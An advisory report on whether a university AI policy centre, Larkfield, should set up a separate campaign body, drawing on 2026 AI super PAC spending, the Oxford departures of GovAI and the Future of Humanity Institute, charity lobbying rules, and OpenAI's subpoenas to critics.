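Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, wants light federal regulation. It spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First, which Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei helped to fund, supports stricter rules and says it spent more than $63 million.

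Their largest contest was the Bores primary, in which Public First spent $15 million for him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. He lost. Across the year, NDTV Profit counted 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates elected to Congress, with two races still undecided, against ten of Public First's 17. These totals overstate Leading the Future's success because it backed many candidates in safe seats. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs won the races they were always going to win, but that most of their money in competitive races backed losers.

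Both networks concentrated on primaries. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. An exception was the South Carolina Senate race, where two committees spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, 2026).

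The filings are hard to follow because each network includes several bodies. The Public First committee (2026) reported spending $3.4 million in the second quarter, a small part of what the whole network spent over the year. Leading the Future also has a non-profit arm, Build American AI, that can run issue advertisements without naming its donors, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026).

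A university or a charity can't give money to either network. A 501(c)(4) organisation can, within the limit on its election work, but researchers should think carefully before it does. Both networks take money from people who build frontier models, so a group that says it speaks for independent science would be siding with one AI company's backers against another's. It would also be choosing between candidates, and in the experiments on trust that did far more damage than recommending a policy.

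### Two departures from Oxford

Two cases at Oxford don't prove that universities can't accommodate work on AI policy, although people sometimes cite them as proof.

GovAI began inside the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005 to study risks to humanity's long-term future. It left in 2021 to become an independent non-profit, the same year its founder, Allan Dafoe, moved to Google DeepMind. GovAI does not seem to have blamed charity law or a ban on lobbying for the move. It has remained mainly a research organisation, so it evidently didn't leave to become a campaign group. Leaving did give it control over its own hiring, contracts and money.

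The institute it left behind closed on 16 April 2024, in what Bostrom called "death by bureaucracy". In its closing statement, the institute described growing "administrative headwinds" in the Faculty of Philosophy, which managed it. The faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. In the institute's final report, the researcher Anders Sandberg described a clash between a fast-moving group and slow university procedures. He gave the example of a small grant that took 308 emails to make available after both the funder and the university had approved it.

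These accounts come from people who lost their institute. Oxford thanked them for their contribution but gave little public explanation. Journalists recalled a controversy over an old email of Bostrom's, which the university did not give as a reason. None of the main accounts attributes the faculty's decision to close the institute to its policy work, although its staff had advised governments for years.

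The freeze began a year before GovAI left, so it may have made independence more attractive, but that is an inference from the dates. There is better evidence that a centre free to say whatever it likes can still fail if another part of the university controls its hiring and grants. Larkfield's director should therefore find out who can freeze the centre's recruitment, and on what grounds, before deciding that lobbying rules are the main obstacle.

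### Keeping linked bodies apart

In *Regan v. Taxation With Representation* (1983), the US Supreme Court upheld the limit on lobbying by charities, partly because a charity can set up a 501(c)(4) affiliate to lobby for it. The Court noted that the tax authorities seemed to require only separate incorporation and records showing that tax-deductible gifts had not paid for lobbying. English charities use a similar arrangement. Amnesty International's British section is a company without charitable status, and a separate charitable trust funds the parts of its work that qualify.

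The charity and the campaign body can easily meet the legal minimum on paper and then break it in practice. Their boards can share members, but each should have enough independent members to outvote the shared ones, and shared members should stay out of decisions about money passing between the two bodies. Each body should keep its own minutes. If the charity lets the campaign body use its mailing list, it should charge what an outsider would pay.

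Shared staff cause most of the difficulty. If a communications manager costs the charity $8,000 a month for 160 hours and spends 40 of those hours on the campaign body's write-in drive, the campaign body owes $2,000 for her time. If her desk, software and administration cost another $1,200 a month, it also owes a quarter of that, for a total of $2,300. A written agreement should set the method in advance, and the campaign body should pay every month. MultiState, a firm that handles lobbying compliance, recommends time sheets with a code for lobbying and calendars showing each meeting with a legislator.

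If the campaign body doesn't pay, the charity has subsidised its lobbying. In the United States, the $2,300 could count towards the charity's own ceiling. In England, the trustees may have spent charitable money outside the charity's purposes. The Future of Life Institute's accounts show how such balances build up. At the end of 2025, three related bodies owed the institute $1.1 million for payroll and other costs, though Future of Life Action and Research, the one whose name suggests campaigning, owed only $2,883. A debt of this kind is not a breach, and the auditors gave the accounts a clean opinion, but an outsider would want to know when the institute expected to be paid.

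A campaign body may safely give money to a charity. A charity may also make a grant to a campaign body for a specific piece of research or education, with written conditions and a report from the recipient on how it spent the money. An unrestricted grant is much riskier, since the campaign body could spend it on lobbying or an election.

If Larkfield's director also chaired a campaign body, the university might reasonably ask that the body not use the name Larkfield at all.

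### What staff give up by leaving

A researcher who leaves a university usually loses her academic title, her doctoral students, her journal subscriptions and the ethics committee that approves her experiments. A researcher in England also loses the protection of the Higher Education (Freedom of Speech) Act 2023, and a campaign group can dismiss staff for disagreeing with its policy far more easily than a university can. American universities can hire foreign researchers on H-1B visas outside the annual cap, which most campaign groups can't. An independent body may also have to prove its eligibility before applying for public research grants.

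Some of these losses are recoverable. GovAI has kept publishing research and training young scholars since it left Oxford, and many universities appoint visiting fellows who keep library access and a university email address. A reputation for neutrality is harder to recover. A committee clerk who wants to know how often models fail safety tests can invite Larkfield from the university without having to justify the choice. If she invites the Larkfield Campaign to License AI, she may also have to find an opposing witness.

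Independence also brings some protection. British universities must answer freedom of information requests, as must many American public universities under state law, so an opponent can ask for a centre's emails about a bill. Independent charities and companies don't normally have to answer these requests. They also can't lose their funding because a vice-chancellor is worried about another department's grant.

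Advocacy organisations can be drawn into lawsuits. In 2025, while defending a lawsuit by Elon Musk over its change of corporate structure, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, according to NBC News. In August a sheriff's deputy delivered one of the subpoenas to Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, at his home. In it, OpenAI asked about links with Musk, but also for messages about the California bill that Newsom was soon to sign. Calvin made the subpoena public in October and accused OpenAI of intimidation.

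OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief in the case supporting part of Musk's argument, and that the company wanted to know who was funding its critics. That was a fair question to ask in the lawsuit, but it doesn't easily explain why OpenAI requested messages about state legislation. Encode denied that Musk funded it. Tyler Johnston, who runs a very small watchdog called The Midas Project, said insurers had refused to cover the group after it received a subpoena.

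A university centre can also face demands for its documents, as the Stanford Internet Observatory did from Congress. A large university has staff lawyers and may pay millions of dollars to defend its researchers, though it may also decide that the centre is no longer worth the trouble. A group with three employees has to find and pay a lawyer while carrying on its work. A new campaign body should therefore buy legal insurance before it publishes anything critical, keep six months' running costs in reserve, and write every email on the assumption that a company's lawyers will read it.

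The freedom of an advocacy organisation is worth these drawbacks when campaigning is the main thing people want to do. Someone who expects to spend most of next year persuading legislators to pass a licensing law will be unhappy in a university, and its administrators will dislike the arrangement too. The drawbacks are too great for a group that mostly does research and wants to endorse a bill once or twice a year.

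Larkfield is in the latter position. It should keep its report and evidence in the university, and it doesn't need a new organisation for the letter, because the director can sign it herself. The write-in drive is the only proposal that clearly needs another home, and an existing group could run it next month without Larkfield's name. The staff should consider starting their own body only if no such group shares their aims, somebody is ready to run it full-time, and donors have promised two years of funding that would not otherwise have gone to research.
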